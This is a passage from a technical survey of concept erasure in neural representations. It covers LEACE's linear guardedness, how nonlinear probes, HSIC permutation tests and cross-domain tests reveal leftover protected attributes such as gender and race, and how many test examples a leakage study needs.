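To see that equal means imply linear guardedness, take any linear predictor $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and a convex loss $L$. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's mean $\mu_s$:

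$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), s) \mid s\big] \;\ge\; L\big(f(\mu_s), s\big)$$

If all the groups have the same mean $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, $f(\mu)$, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant guess.

The proof in the other direction is easiest to follow for two groups. Code the attribute as 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the share of people with the value 1. The best constant guess is then $p$. If no linear predictor has a lower log loss, a small change in the weights away from zero can't help, so the gradient of the loss at that point must be zero:

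$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - s)\,x\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, s) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$$

Since neither group is empty, $p(1-p)$ isn't zero, and the two means must be equal.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean square, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. In general it rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, finds the component that correlates with the attribute, scales that component back and subtracts it. For a two-valued attribute and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

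$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The fraction measures how far a vector leans towards one group, allowing for correlations between coordinates. The formula then moves the vector back by that amount along the line between the two means. In the second example, it turns $(x_1, x_1 + s)$ into $(x_1, x_1)$, which removes only $s$. Setting $x_2$ to zero also achieves linear guardedness, but the mean squared change to the vectors is twice as large.

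LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP on real vectors. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier able to beat the majority guess. On the biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

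### What the guarantee covers

The theorem does not cover accuracy, and the gap can be much bigger than in the product example. Suppose a representation is a single number. In one group, 99% of people have the value $+1$ and 1% have $-99$, and in the other group the signs are reversed. Both means are zero, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. Yet guessing the group from the sign is right 99% of the time. Few real representations are this lopsided, but the example shows that linear guardedness does not always prevent accurate linear classification.

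It also shows that even when every linear score must have the same average in both groups, a rule that accepts positive scores can accept 99% of one group and 1% of the other. He and colleagues similarly point out that equal means do not force every linear ranking to have an AUC of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

The guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute the means and covariances. The theorem ensures that a linear probe trained and scored on those same vectors will output a constant, so that result is not evidence about other vectors. On new data the estimated means are slightly off, and a linear probe may detect the difference. He and colleagues show that, when the original signal is strong, the squared size of this difference is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples used for fitting. The difference is measured after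 rescaling the vectors to vary equally in every direction. Doubling $n$ halves the squared difference and shrinks the difference itself by about 29%.

A linear probe tested on a whole population can also miss information that is recoverable within a subgroup. In the product example, $s = x_2$ among people with $x_1 = +1$, so the simplest linear probe can recover their attribute from the second coordinate. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be guarded in a whole set of biographies and still be recoverable among the nurses. To reduce this risk, they trained each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

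### Information relative to a reader

The vector in the product example contains one bit of information about the attribute, yet a linear probe finds none. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that makes sense of both figures. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer must always have the option of ignoring the vector. The remaining uncertainty about the attribute $S$, given the representation $Z$, is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

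$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](S)\big]$$

Here $f[Z](S)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the true attribute value after seeing the vector. If $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest loss possible without the vector, the usable information is the improvement that the vector allows:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid Z)$$

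If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. The product example has zero bits of usable information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regressions, and one bit if $\mathcal{V}$ also contains networks with two hidden units. A representation is linearly guarded if the usable information is zero for the logistic family, and fully guarded if it is zero for every family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information but very little that is usable.

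A linear probe's failure is then a sound measurement, but only of the information a linear probe can use. Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors, but Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate of usable information in terms of the sample size and the complexity of the family of probes. For typical families, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

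Processing the vector can increase usable information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a program replaces $(x_1, x_2)$ with the single number $|x_1 + x_2|$, the information available to a logistic regression goes from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Given the public key, the encrypted text determines the original, so both contain the same information about any label, but predicting the label is far easier after decryption.

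The layers of a neural network turn complicated patterns in the input into features that a simple final layer can use. So if a linear probe fails to detect protected information in one layer, a linear probe may still detect it in the next.

### A classifier on top of a classifier

*Null It Out* gave a reason why linear guarding might nevertheless be enough for fair decisions. Many neural classifiers consist of a complicated encoder followed by one linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues argued that if no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors this last layer receives, the layer can't take gender into account. Two of them, Ravfogel and Goldberg, later worked with Cotterell on *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which points out a flaw in this argument. The last layer's scores are linear, but a classifier with several classes then turns them into probabilities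 with softmax or picks the class with the highest score, and neither operation is linear.

Their counterexample has the same geometry as the product example, with one group in two opposite quadrants of the plane and the other group in the remaining two. The classifier has four classes, with weights

$$\alpha(1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,-1), \quad \alpha(1,-1)$$

A vector at $(1,1)$ gets the scores $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$. With $\alpha = 3$, softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.5%, and vectors at the other corners get the same probability for their own classes. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the group, so a second linear classifier can recover the attribute from the predicted class alone. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell extend the construction to other arrangements in which lines divide the space into regions that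 each contain only one group.

They also prove a reassuring result for classifiers that answer only yes or no. If the representation carries less than a given amount of usable information about a two-valued attribute, so does the answer. But the proof assumes a simplified family of models whose probabilities can take only two values, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary logistic regression isn't in this family, and for it the result fails. In the product example, the rule $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ says yes to half of one group and to nobody in the other. The answer carries 0.31 bits about the attribute, although an ordinary logistic regression can extract nothing from the vectors. (By the standard of the simplified family, those vectors weren't guarded to begin with.)

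A second result uses accuracy instead of loss and applies to ordinary linear rules. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear rule predicts the group with accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above 50%. Then, under any linear yes-or-no rule, the share of yes decisions differs between the groups by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the product example, $\varepsilon$ is 25 percentage points, so the limit is 50 points, and the rule above reaches it.

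The researchers tested how much this matters on real vectors, using the biographies and BERT. They first erased gender with R-LACE, which searches for the projection on which the best linear adversary does worst. Classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender in practice. The researchers then trained a two-stage classifier to reveal gender through an intermediate label. With between four and eight possible labels, it recovered gender perfectly. These labels were optimized to reveal gender and were not professions, so the experiment shows how much a softmax layer could leak. An ordinary profession classifier may leak much less.

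Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leak in a footnote and correctly observe that one classifier stacked on another is not a linear model. But the argument about the last layer still fails, because a model that sorts people into 28 professions has to choose one for each person, and anyone can feed those choices into another model.

### How large the gap is

The clearest recent measurements come from He and colleagues, who applied LEACE to photographs of faces from CelebA, a public dataset that labels each picture with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling". Four widely used image models turned the photographs into vectors. The researchers chose 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the task and erasing the other, and kept all pictures of the same person on the same side of the split between training and test data. They then tried to recover the erased attribute:

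| Probe, after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges cover the four image models. The theorem guarantees the 0.500, and the small excess on new people is roughly what one would expect from errors in the estimated means. A small neural network could still recover the attributes almost as well after LEACE as before, although someone who ran only linear probes would have concluded that they were nearly gone. When He and colleagues compared people with the same task label, the better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of the advantage over chance that it had before erasure.

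Erasure made more difference on chest X-rays, where the researchers erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.822 to 0.606. The AUC of the better of the two attackers fell from 0.870 to 0.771, which is still well above chance.

The gap between linear and nonlinear models also matters for legitimate uses of the same X-rays, such as diagnosis. Chest tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung, so erasing information about the tubes also made a collapsed lung harder to detect. The AUC of a linear model for detecting it dropped from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a small neural network dropped only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors, in a form that linear models could no longer use.

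Researchers who design erasure methods expect results like these. Akbari and colleagues list INLP, R-LACE and LEACE among the methods that don't withstand nonlinear adversaries, and Simai and colleagues call linear erasure provable but incomplete. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their means. One version of their method applies a form of LEACE first, because their measure of the difference between distributions doesn't explicitly force the means to be equal. A method designed to defeat nonlinear probes can therefore still leave protected information that a linear probe can find, so it makes sense to run both kinds of probe.

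### When a linear test is enough

A linear test is enough when the final product is a linear score. Suppose an insurer predicts each customer's costs with a linear regression on vectors edited by LEACE. The average prediction will be the same for men and women, exactly on the data used for the edit and approximately on new customers. If the insurer needs only equal averages, nonlinear information in the vectors does no harm as long as nobody else gets the vectors.

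The accuracy of the best linear rule is the relevant measure for a single yes-or-no decision based on a linear score, but a probe trained to minimise log loss may not find that rule. Searching for it directly is difficult when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. If the decision rule is already fixed, it is simpler to count how often each group receives a yes.

The defence no longer holds if a later step is nonlinear, such as a choice among several classes, a neural network that a recipient trains on the vectors, or any later layers of the same model. He and colleagues advise anyone who releases vectors to assume that linear guarantees cover only linear methods. If nonlinear attackers are a concern, they recommend nonlinear erasure that takes account of the task, or protection outside the vectors, such as restricted access and legal agreements.

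One argument for linear methods is that neural networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in space. If a network mostly uses linearly encoded information about a concept, linear erasure might remove most of what it uses. Belrose and colleagues tested a version of this on language models, using LEACE to erase linearly encoded part-of-speech information at every layer in turn and fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied heavily on linearly encoded information about parts of speech. But the experiment doesn't show whether it also used a nonlinear encoding, because LEACE would have left that in place.

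The model in this experiment had finished training, and Belrose and colleagues left open what would happen if someone built such erasure into training, since the model might then learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that this can happen. In their experiments on bird photographs, where the background indicated the type of bird, LEACE could leave information in the covariances between coordinates, and a quadratic probe recovered it. Likewise, in the product example, both groups have a mean of zero, but the covariance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $+1$ in one group and $-1$ in the other.

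## How hard must one search before concluding that the information is gone?

Linear probes miss a lot of information, so most recent studies of erasure also train a nonlinear probe. But one nonlinear probe may recover an attribute that another misses. Several erasure methods seemed to remove almost all of the protected information until someone tested them with a different probe.

### FaRM and a stronger set of probes

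Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced an erasure method named FaRM. It uses the rate-distortion function from the theory of data compression, which gives the number of bits per vector that it takes to store a set of vectors to a precision $\epsilon$. For $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, arranged as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the function is

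$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\, ZZ^\top\Big)$$

A set of vectors takes more bits to encode when the vectors spread out in more directions. FaRM trains a network to spread out the vectors within each group, so that the members of a group have little in common for a classifier to learn. If the later task is unknown, FaRM also spreads out the whole set, to preserve other information. If the task is known, it trains the encoder on that task and keeps the whole set compact, so that the groups have to overlap.

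The results looked good. A nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from single-word vectors fell from 100% to 53.9%, whereas the linear method INLP had left it at 86.3%. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the probe's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 55.6%, against a baseline of 53.9%, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%. The probe was the neural network classifier from the Python library scikit-learn, which Simai and colleagues describe as having a single hidden layer of 100 units and as the usual nonlinear adversary in much of the earlier work on erasure.

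Akbari and colleagues reran FaRM and several other methods and tested the resulting representations with a larger set of probes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units from three random starting points, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel at seven settings, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. No earlier method brought that accuracy close to chance. The table compares the leakage that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi reported for FaRM with the smallest leakage that Akbari and colleagues found for any earlier method. FaRM was one of those methods, so it must have leaked at least that much.

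| Vectors | FaRM, original test | Best earlier method, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT left unchanged | 1.7 points | 8 points |
| Biographies, BERT trained on the task | 7.4 points | 14 points |
| Sentiment tweets, BERT trained on the task | 0.2 points | 13 points |
| Mention tweets, BERT trained on the task | 0.3 points | 12 points |

For the three rows where BERT was trained on the task, the original figures are differences in F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, while the new ones are differences in accuracy. Retraining FaRM may also have produced somewhat different vectors. Taking the best of ten probes raises the score by luck, but with 8,000 test examples it adds less than a point on average. None of this seems likely to explain gaps of 12 or 13 points on the tweets. Running the old and new probes on the same FaRM vectors would test this directly.

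The new results therefore refute the claim that FaRM withstands nonlinear probes, but only for BERT's vectors on these two datasets. Akbari and colleagues did not retest the single-word vectors, or the tweets labelled by gender and age on which the original probe scored exactly at the baseline. The original scores still correctly measure what one small network could learn.

FaRM's objective gives a reason to expect leaks. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ contains only average products of coordinates, which stay the same if every vector in a group changes sign. Suppose the vectors lie on a sphere, with one group spread evenly over the northern half and the other over the southern half. By this measure, each group is as spread out as the whole set, so the objective can't improve further, yet a linear probe could separate the groups perfectly. Training evidently didn't produce this arrangement, but the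 objective doesn't rule it out.

A hidden layer can also be enough for one purpose and too little for another. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to nonlinear classifiers. They train a network $f$ with one hidden layer to predict the attribute, then move each vector towards the boundary where the network is undecided:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

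Iskander and colleagues repeat this with new networks, and for a linear $f$ the formula reduces to INLP's projection. They judged the effect on decisions by the gap in true positive rates between groups. A network with one hidden layer may well be enough to narrow that gap, but the gap can shrink while the vectors still reveal the attribute. When they tested single-word vectors with a different kind of classifier, a nonlinear support vector machine, it still identified gender with 69.9% accuracy. This was much lower than the 92.5% to 96.2% for the methods they compared, but still far above chance.

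### A probe that failed to train

A probe may be flexible enough to detect the attribute in principle and still fail to learn how. Akbari and colleagues found a clear case when testing a simplified version of their method, which used a single encoder with four hidden layers. Their neural probes scored at chance on the encoder's vectors, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When they compressed the vectors with a further processing step and trained the neural probes again, the probes did about as well as the support vector machine.

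Processing can't add information about the attribute, so that information must already have been in the vectors. Akbari and colleagues say the earlier failure was due to difficulty in training. Three restarts of the same network had not revealed the problem, because all three had difficulty with the same vectors, but a different kind of classifier revealed it.

A probe with more layers does not necessarily detect more leakage either. On the biographies, Akbari and colleagues compared their usual ten probes with a network of five hidden layers and with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The usual probes detected more leakage than the deep network or the random forests.

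They also suggest looking at a probe's accuracy on its own training data. If a flexible network can't fit that data, the groups probably overlap closely. As their method proceeded, the training accuracy of the five-layer network fell to nearly chance. The network for this test must be chosen sensibly, since a large enough one can memorise any finite set of distinct vectors, even if they have no relation to the attribute.

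Plots and clustering give weaker evidence than probes that the information is gone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi plotted debiased word vectors in two dimensions, and the male and female words no longer formed separate groups. They also sorted the vectors into two clusters and measured how well these matched gender, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. The match fell from 99.9% to 0.006% with FaRM and to 0.31% with INLP. Yet their neural probe could still identify gender from the INLP vectors 86.3% of the time, so vectors can retain a lot of information about gender even when their clusters barely match it.

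### Automating the search

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) chose their probes with automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries different data preparation methods, classifiers and settings and keeps what works best. They tested eight debiasing methods on six datasets, including criminal records, where the protected attribute was ethnicity, and bank customer records, where it was age. Two of the datasets came from the US census for Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these two because AutoML predicted race from the original data much better than linear models did, which suggested a complicated relationship that would be hard to remove.

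The study involved about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits, but 216,000 of the model fits came from trying out settings before any attack began. The researchers tried 100 settings with threefold cross-validation for each of 720 combinations of method, dataset and random split of the data. They then retrained each model at 11 strengths of debiasing, which produced 7,920 sets of vectors from the second-to-last layer, and ran about 14 AutoML fits on each set. The search was therefore very broad across methods and datasets, but for any one set of vectors it was about as large as the ten probes of Akbari and colleagues.

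The results divided the methods into two groups. At high debiasing strengths, AutoML fell to about chance on four of them:

- BinaryMI, whose units switch on or off at random with learned probabilities
- a version of BinaryMI that rounds the units' values and has no randomness
- VFAE and ICVAE, two autoencoders that add random noise to their vectors

AutoML stayed well above chance, at many or all strengths, on the other four:

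- a classifier trained with gradient reversal
- Deep Domain Confusion, which penalises differences between the groups' distributions
- NVP, which collects information about the attribute in one coordinate and sets it to zero
- LFR, a method from 2013 that began this line of research, in a software version that returned the same vector every time

The four leaky methods all compute their vectors without randomness or rounding, and Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If each layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, no layer loses any information. The input $X$ can in principle be worked out from the vector $Z$, so

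$$I(Z;S) = I(X;S)$$

They argue that this holds for any deterministic network whose activation function (the nonlinear function a layer applies to each number) never gives the same output for two different inputs. This claim is too strong, because a layer whose weights are all zero gives everybody the same vector, whatever the activation function, and a layer can also ignore one coordinate of its input. The theorem must also assume that the weights give different outputs for different inputs. Nearly all possible weights do this for a finite list of people, but training a network to erase information might lead to one of the exceptions.

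Even so, the difficulty is real. To erase gender without adding noise, an encoder has to map men and women to the same vectors, with the same ratio of men to women at each one. Moving their vectors close together may defeat a weak probe without removing any information. Rounding makes nearby vectors identical, and noise makes them hard to tell apart.

The experiments don't show that the theorem is the main cause of the leaks. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, but the gradient-reversal classifier still didn't consistently remove the attribute when it used ReLU. The researchers also chose each model's settings for task performance with debiasing switched off. Settings chosen for erasure might have helped some of the deterministic methods, particularly gradient reversal, which is sensitive to such choices.

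### Undoing the erasure

If an erasure map is invertible, anyone who knows it can reverse it and attack the original vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger raise a version of this objection against FaRM and a later relative, KRaM, saying that both learn invertible functions that become nearly non-invertible only through training. Their own method projects the vectors onto a smaller space, and no one can reverse that projection exactly. They choose how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer makes the erasure stronger but loses more information.

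Simai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover hidden information by reversing the map that hid it. They took internal vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, for toxic and harmless prompts. MiMiC, a published method for making the model's output less toxic, changes such vectors so that the mean and covariance of one group match those of the other. New probes identified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the vectors that MiMiC had changed. After the researchers applied the inverse of MiMiC's map, new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors.

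MiMiC is a steering method, not the erasure method that Simai and colleagues propose. Their method scored 77.1% and has no inverse, because it compresses each vector through a code of only 512 numbers. An ordinary probing test would have ranked MiMiC as safer, but an attacker who knew the maps would learn more from MiMiC's vectors.

A map that can't be inverted may still erase nothing about the attribute, for example if it only deletes an unrelated coordinate. The 77.1% accuracy is also well above the chance level of 50%. It may be impossible to remove all of that excess without damaging other content, since a prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

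### Measuring dependence without a probe

A researcher can also measure the dependence between vectors and labels directly. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of people to see whether those with similar vectors tend to belong to the same group.

A kernel is a function that measures similarity. For vectors, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z, z') = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

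which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. For labels, a simple kernel is 1 if two people belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. With $n$ people, the vector similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ and the label similarities another, $L$. The usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

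Multiplying $L$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts the average of each row and column. The trace is then the sum, over all pairs, of vector similarity times centred label similarity.

Take the four corners of the square from the product example, where opposite corners belong to the same group and a linear probe gains nothing. After centring, the label similarity is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ for two corners in the same group and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for two corners in different groups. If the vector kernel is the ordinary dot product, everything cancels and HSIC is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma^2 = 2$, a corner's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.135 to the opposite corner and 0.368 to each of its two neighbours. HSIC is then

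$$\frac{4}{16}\Big(\frac{1 + 0.135}{2} - \frac{2 \times 0.368}{2}\Big) \approx 0.050$$

The Gaussian kernel therefore detects the dependence that the linear one misses, and with unlimited data it would detect any dependence.

The HSIC value is hard to interpret by itself, though. If every coordinate in the example shrinks to a tenth of its size, HSIC falls by a factor of about 4,000, even though the vectors still determine the group. An encoder could therefore lower HSIC by shrinking its vectors. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both rescale the vectors so that size alone doesn't affect the result. The estimate is also biased upwards in finite samples, so it stays above zero even for independent data.

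Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC as a training objective. Let $X$ be the original vector, $X_i$ the input to round $i$, $Z$ the output of that round's encoder and $Y$ the task label. The encoder minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

The weights $\tau$ set how strongly the encoder is trained to preserve each kind of information, and the last term drops out if task labels are unavailable. After each round, a second step finds nonlinear functions of $Z$ that vary with the information worth keeping but have no covariance with the attribute, as measured through the kernel. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Single encoders trained without these rounds stopped improving before accuracy in predicting the attribute fell to chance.

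Removing the last traces took the longest. Erasing the information from unchanged BERT vectors for the biographies, without task labels, took about 480 seconds. Lowering a probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 60% took about a third of that time, and lowering it from 60% to chance took the rest.

The density-matching method of Saillenfest and Lemberger uses a closely related measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD passes both groups' vectors through the kernel's functions and measures the distance between the two averages. For two groups of equal size and the label kernel above, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared MMD.

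A low HSIC during training has the same weakness as a training-time adversary's poor score, because the encoder learned to produce a low value. Both HSIC-based erasure methods also approximate the kernel with a limited number of random functions to save memory. A fair test has to use new data, and preferably the exact kernel.

### Several probes and a permutation test

Simai and colleagues ran such a test on their autoencoder. They train its encoder $e$ and its decoder $d$, which also receives the true label $s$, to minimise

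$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - d(e(x_i), s_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}\big(e(X), S\big)$$

The reconstruction term has a basis in information theory. If the erased vector $Z$ is independent of $S$, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid S) - H(X \mid Z, S)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains when the decoder has the erased vector and the label, so better reconstruction means that $Z$ preserves more of $X$.

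Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together give a representation that reveals nothing about the attribute and preserves as much of the rest as possible. But the theorem assumes independence, so it doesn't establish whether a trained encoder has achieved it, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the training procedure. The amount of training also matters. On the biographies, a probe identified gender with 60.4% accuracy after 200 passes through the data and 54.7% after 500, while profession accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%.

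Their main probe was a network with five hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it from three random starting points and reported the highest accuracy. They then tried three other kinds of probe on the same erased vectors. One was nearest neighbours, which stores the training vectors and predicts the most common label among those closest to a new vector.

| Probe | Biographies, gender | Mention tweets, race | Sentiment tweets, race |
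|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No probe was the strongest in every case. On the mention tweets, leakage was 2.8 points when measured with the network and 7.2 points with nearest neighbours. The researchers tried only two settings for nearest neighbours and seven for the support vector machine, so the kind of classifier mattered more here than the number of settings tried.

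Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the choice of a neural probe. That is reasonable for the biographies and the sentiment tweets, where every result is within about 3 points of the baseline. For the mention tweets, however, the choice of probe changes the estimated leakage by a factor of more than two. The comparison with other erasure methods could also change, because Simai and colleagues report the extra probes only for their own method.

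They also ran a permutation test, which needs no trained classifier. It computes HSIC between the erased vectors and the labels on new data, then shuffles the labels and recomputes it. Shuffling breaks any connection between vectors and labels, so 500 repetitions show how large HSIC tends to be when the two are unrelated. If the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. The shuffled values have the same upward bias as the real one, so the bias doesn't cause false alarms.

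They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of tweets at each of three sizes:

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the vectors were independent of race, the test would reject about one sample in 20 at every size. Four or more rejections in 20 samples would happen less than 2% of the time, and 13 or more almost never. The erased vectors therefore still depend on race. A study of the same encoder that stopped at 1,000 tweets would have missed this, because all 20 samples would have passed.

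The remaining dependence is much weaker than before. On the mention tweets, HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84. Since HSIC is proportional to the square of the distance between the groups' averages, that distance fell by a factor of about 9. Neither number measures how accurately an attacker could identify the race of a tweet's author, so the permutation test complements the probes but can't replace them.

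Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off, defined as task accuracy minus leakage. This makes the published results look better than a typical run, though it needn't favour their method over the others, since they did the same for every method. If the five runs differed only through random noise, the lowest leakage among them would be about 1.2 standard deviations below the average. The bias here should be smaller because the choice also depended on task accuracy. Akbari and colleagues were more cautious and reported their lowest trade-off curve.

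Taking the highest score from three probe restarts tests one encoder more thoroughly, but it doesn't correct for selecting which encoder seed to report. A company that will release only one encoder can reasonably pick the best, as long as it then measures that encoder's leakage again.

### How many test examples are enough?

The number of test examples limits how small a leak a probe can reveal. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a probe is right 52% of the time. If it were only guessing, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ examples would be

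$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% is 1.3 standard errors above chance. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 11% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 points, so 52% is four standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well about 3 times in 100,000.

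Researchers should calculate how large a test set they need before a study begins. For an 80% chance of detecting a leak of size $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about $1.55/\delta^2$ examples. That is about 3,900 for a leak of 2 percentage points, 15,500 for 1 point and 62,000 for half a point. With only 1,000 examples, a test would miss a 2-point leak about two times out of three.

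Reporting how large a leak the result cannot rule out also helps. If a probe scores exactly 50% on 1,000 examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 52.6%. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 50.8%. But these limits apply only to the probe tested. On the mention tweets, replacing a neural network with nearest neighbours raised accuracy by 4.4 points, almost nine times the standard error for 10,000 examples. Testing the network alone on more examples would have measured its accuracy more precisely but would not have revealed this additional leakage.

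## When does a probe overstate leakage?

If a probe beats the baseline on held-out examples by more than noise can explain, there is a real statistical link between the vectors and the protected attribute. But the link may exist only in the data the researcher collected, or depend on people who appear in both the training and the test data. The researcher may also have tried many probes and reported the best one. In any of these cases, the score can be much higher than a probe would get on other people's vectors.

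### Taking the Twitter probes to new data

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, raised this objection to Elazar and Goldberg's finding that new probes could recover gender and age from debiased vectors of tweets. They reran the mention-detection experiments with the original code, but set aside 10,000 test tweets whose authors didn't appear in the training data. They then applied the trained probes, without retraining them, to two new sets of tweets, one from the company Crowdflower and one they built from 100 authors, and to blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. They balanced every collection, so the baseline is always 50%.

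| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

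Of the 16 scores on new collections, 14 are within 2 points of chance. The two exceptions, both after debiasing, are 55.1% for age on blogs, which is higher than the probe's score on the original collection, and 52.6% for gender on the tweets by 100 authors. The age probe for the encoder trained without an adversary scored 67.9% on the original collection but at most 51.0% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues also mark both Crowdflower scores and the 50.6% for age on blogs as significantly different from chance, though these differences are small.

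They distinguish three kinds of correlation that a probe can exploit:

- A *prevalent* correlation holds in most contexts. Phrases such as "as a mother" and "as a guy" indicate gender almost anywhere.
- A *sample-specific* correlation holds in one domain or collection. The word "bling" might go with one age group in reviews of accessories and with another in reviews of films.
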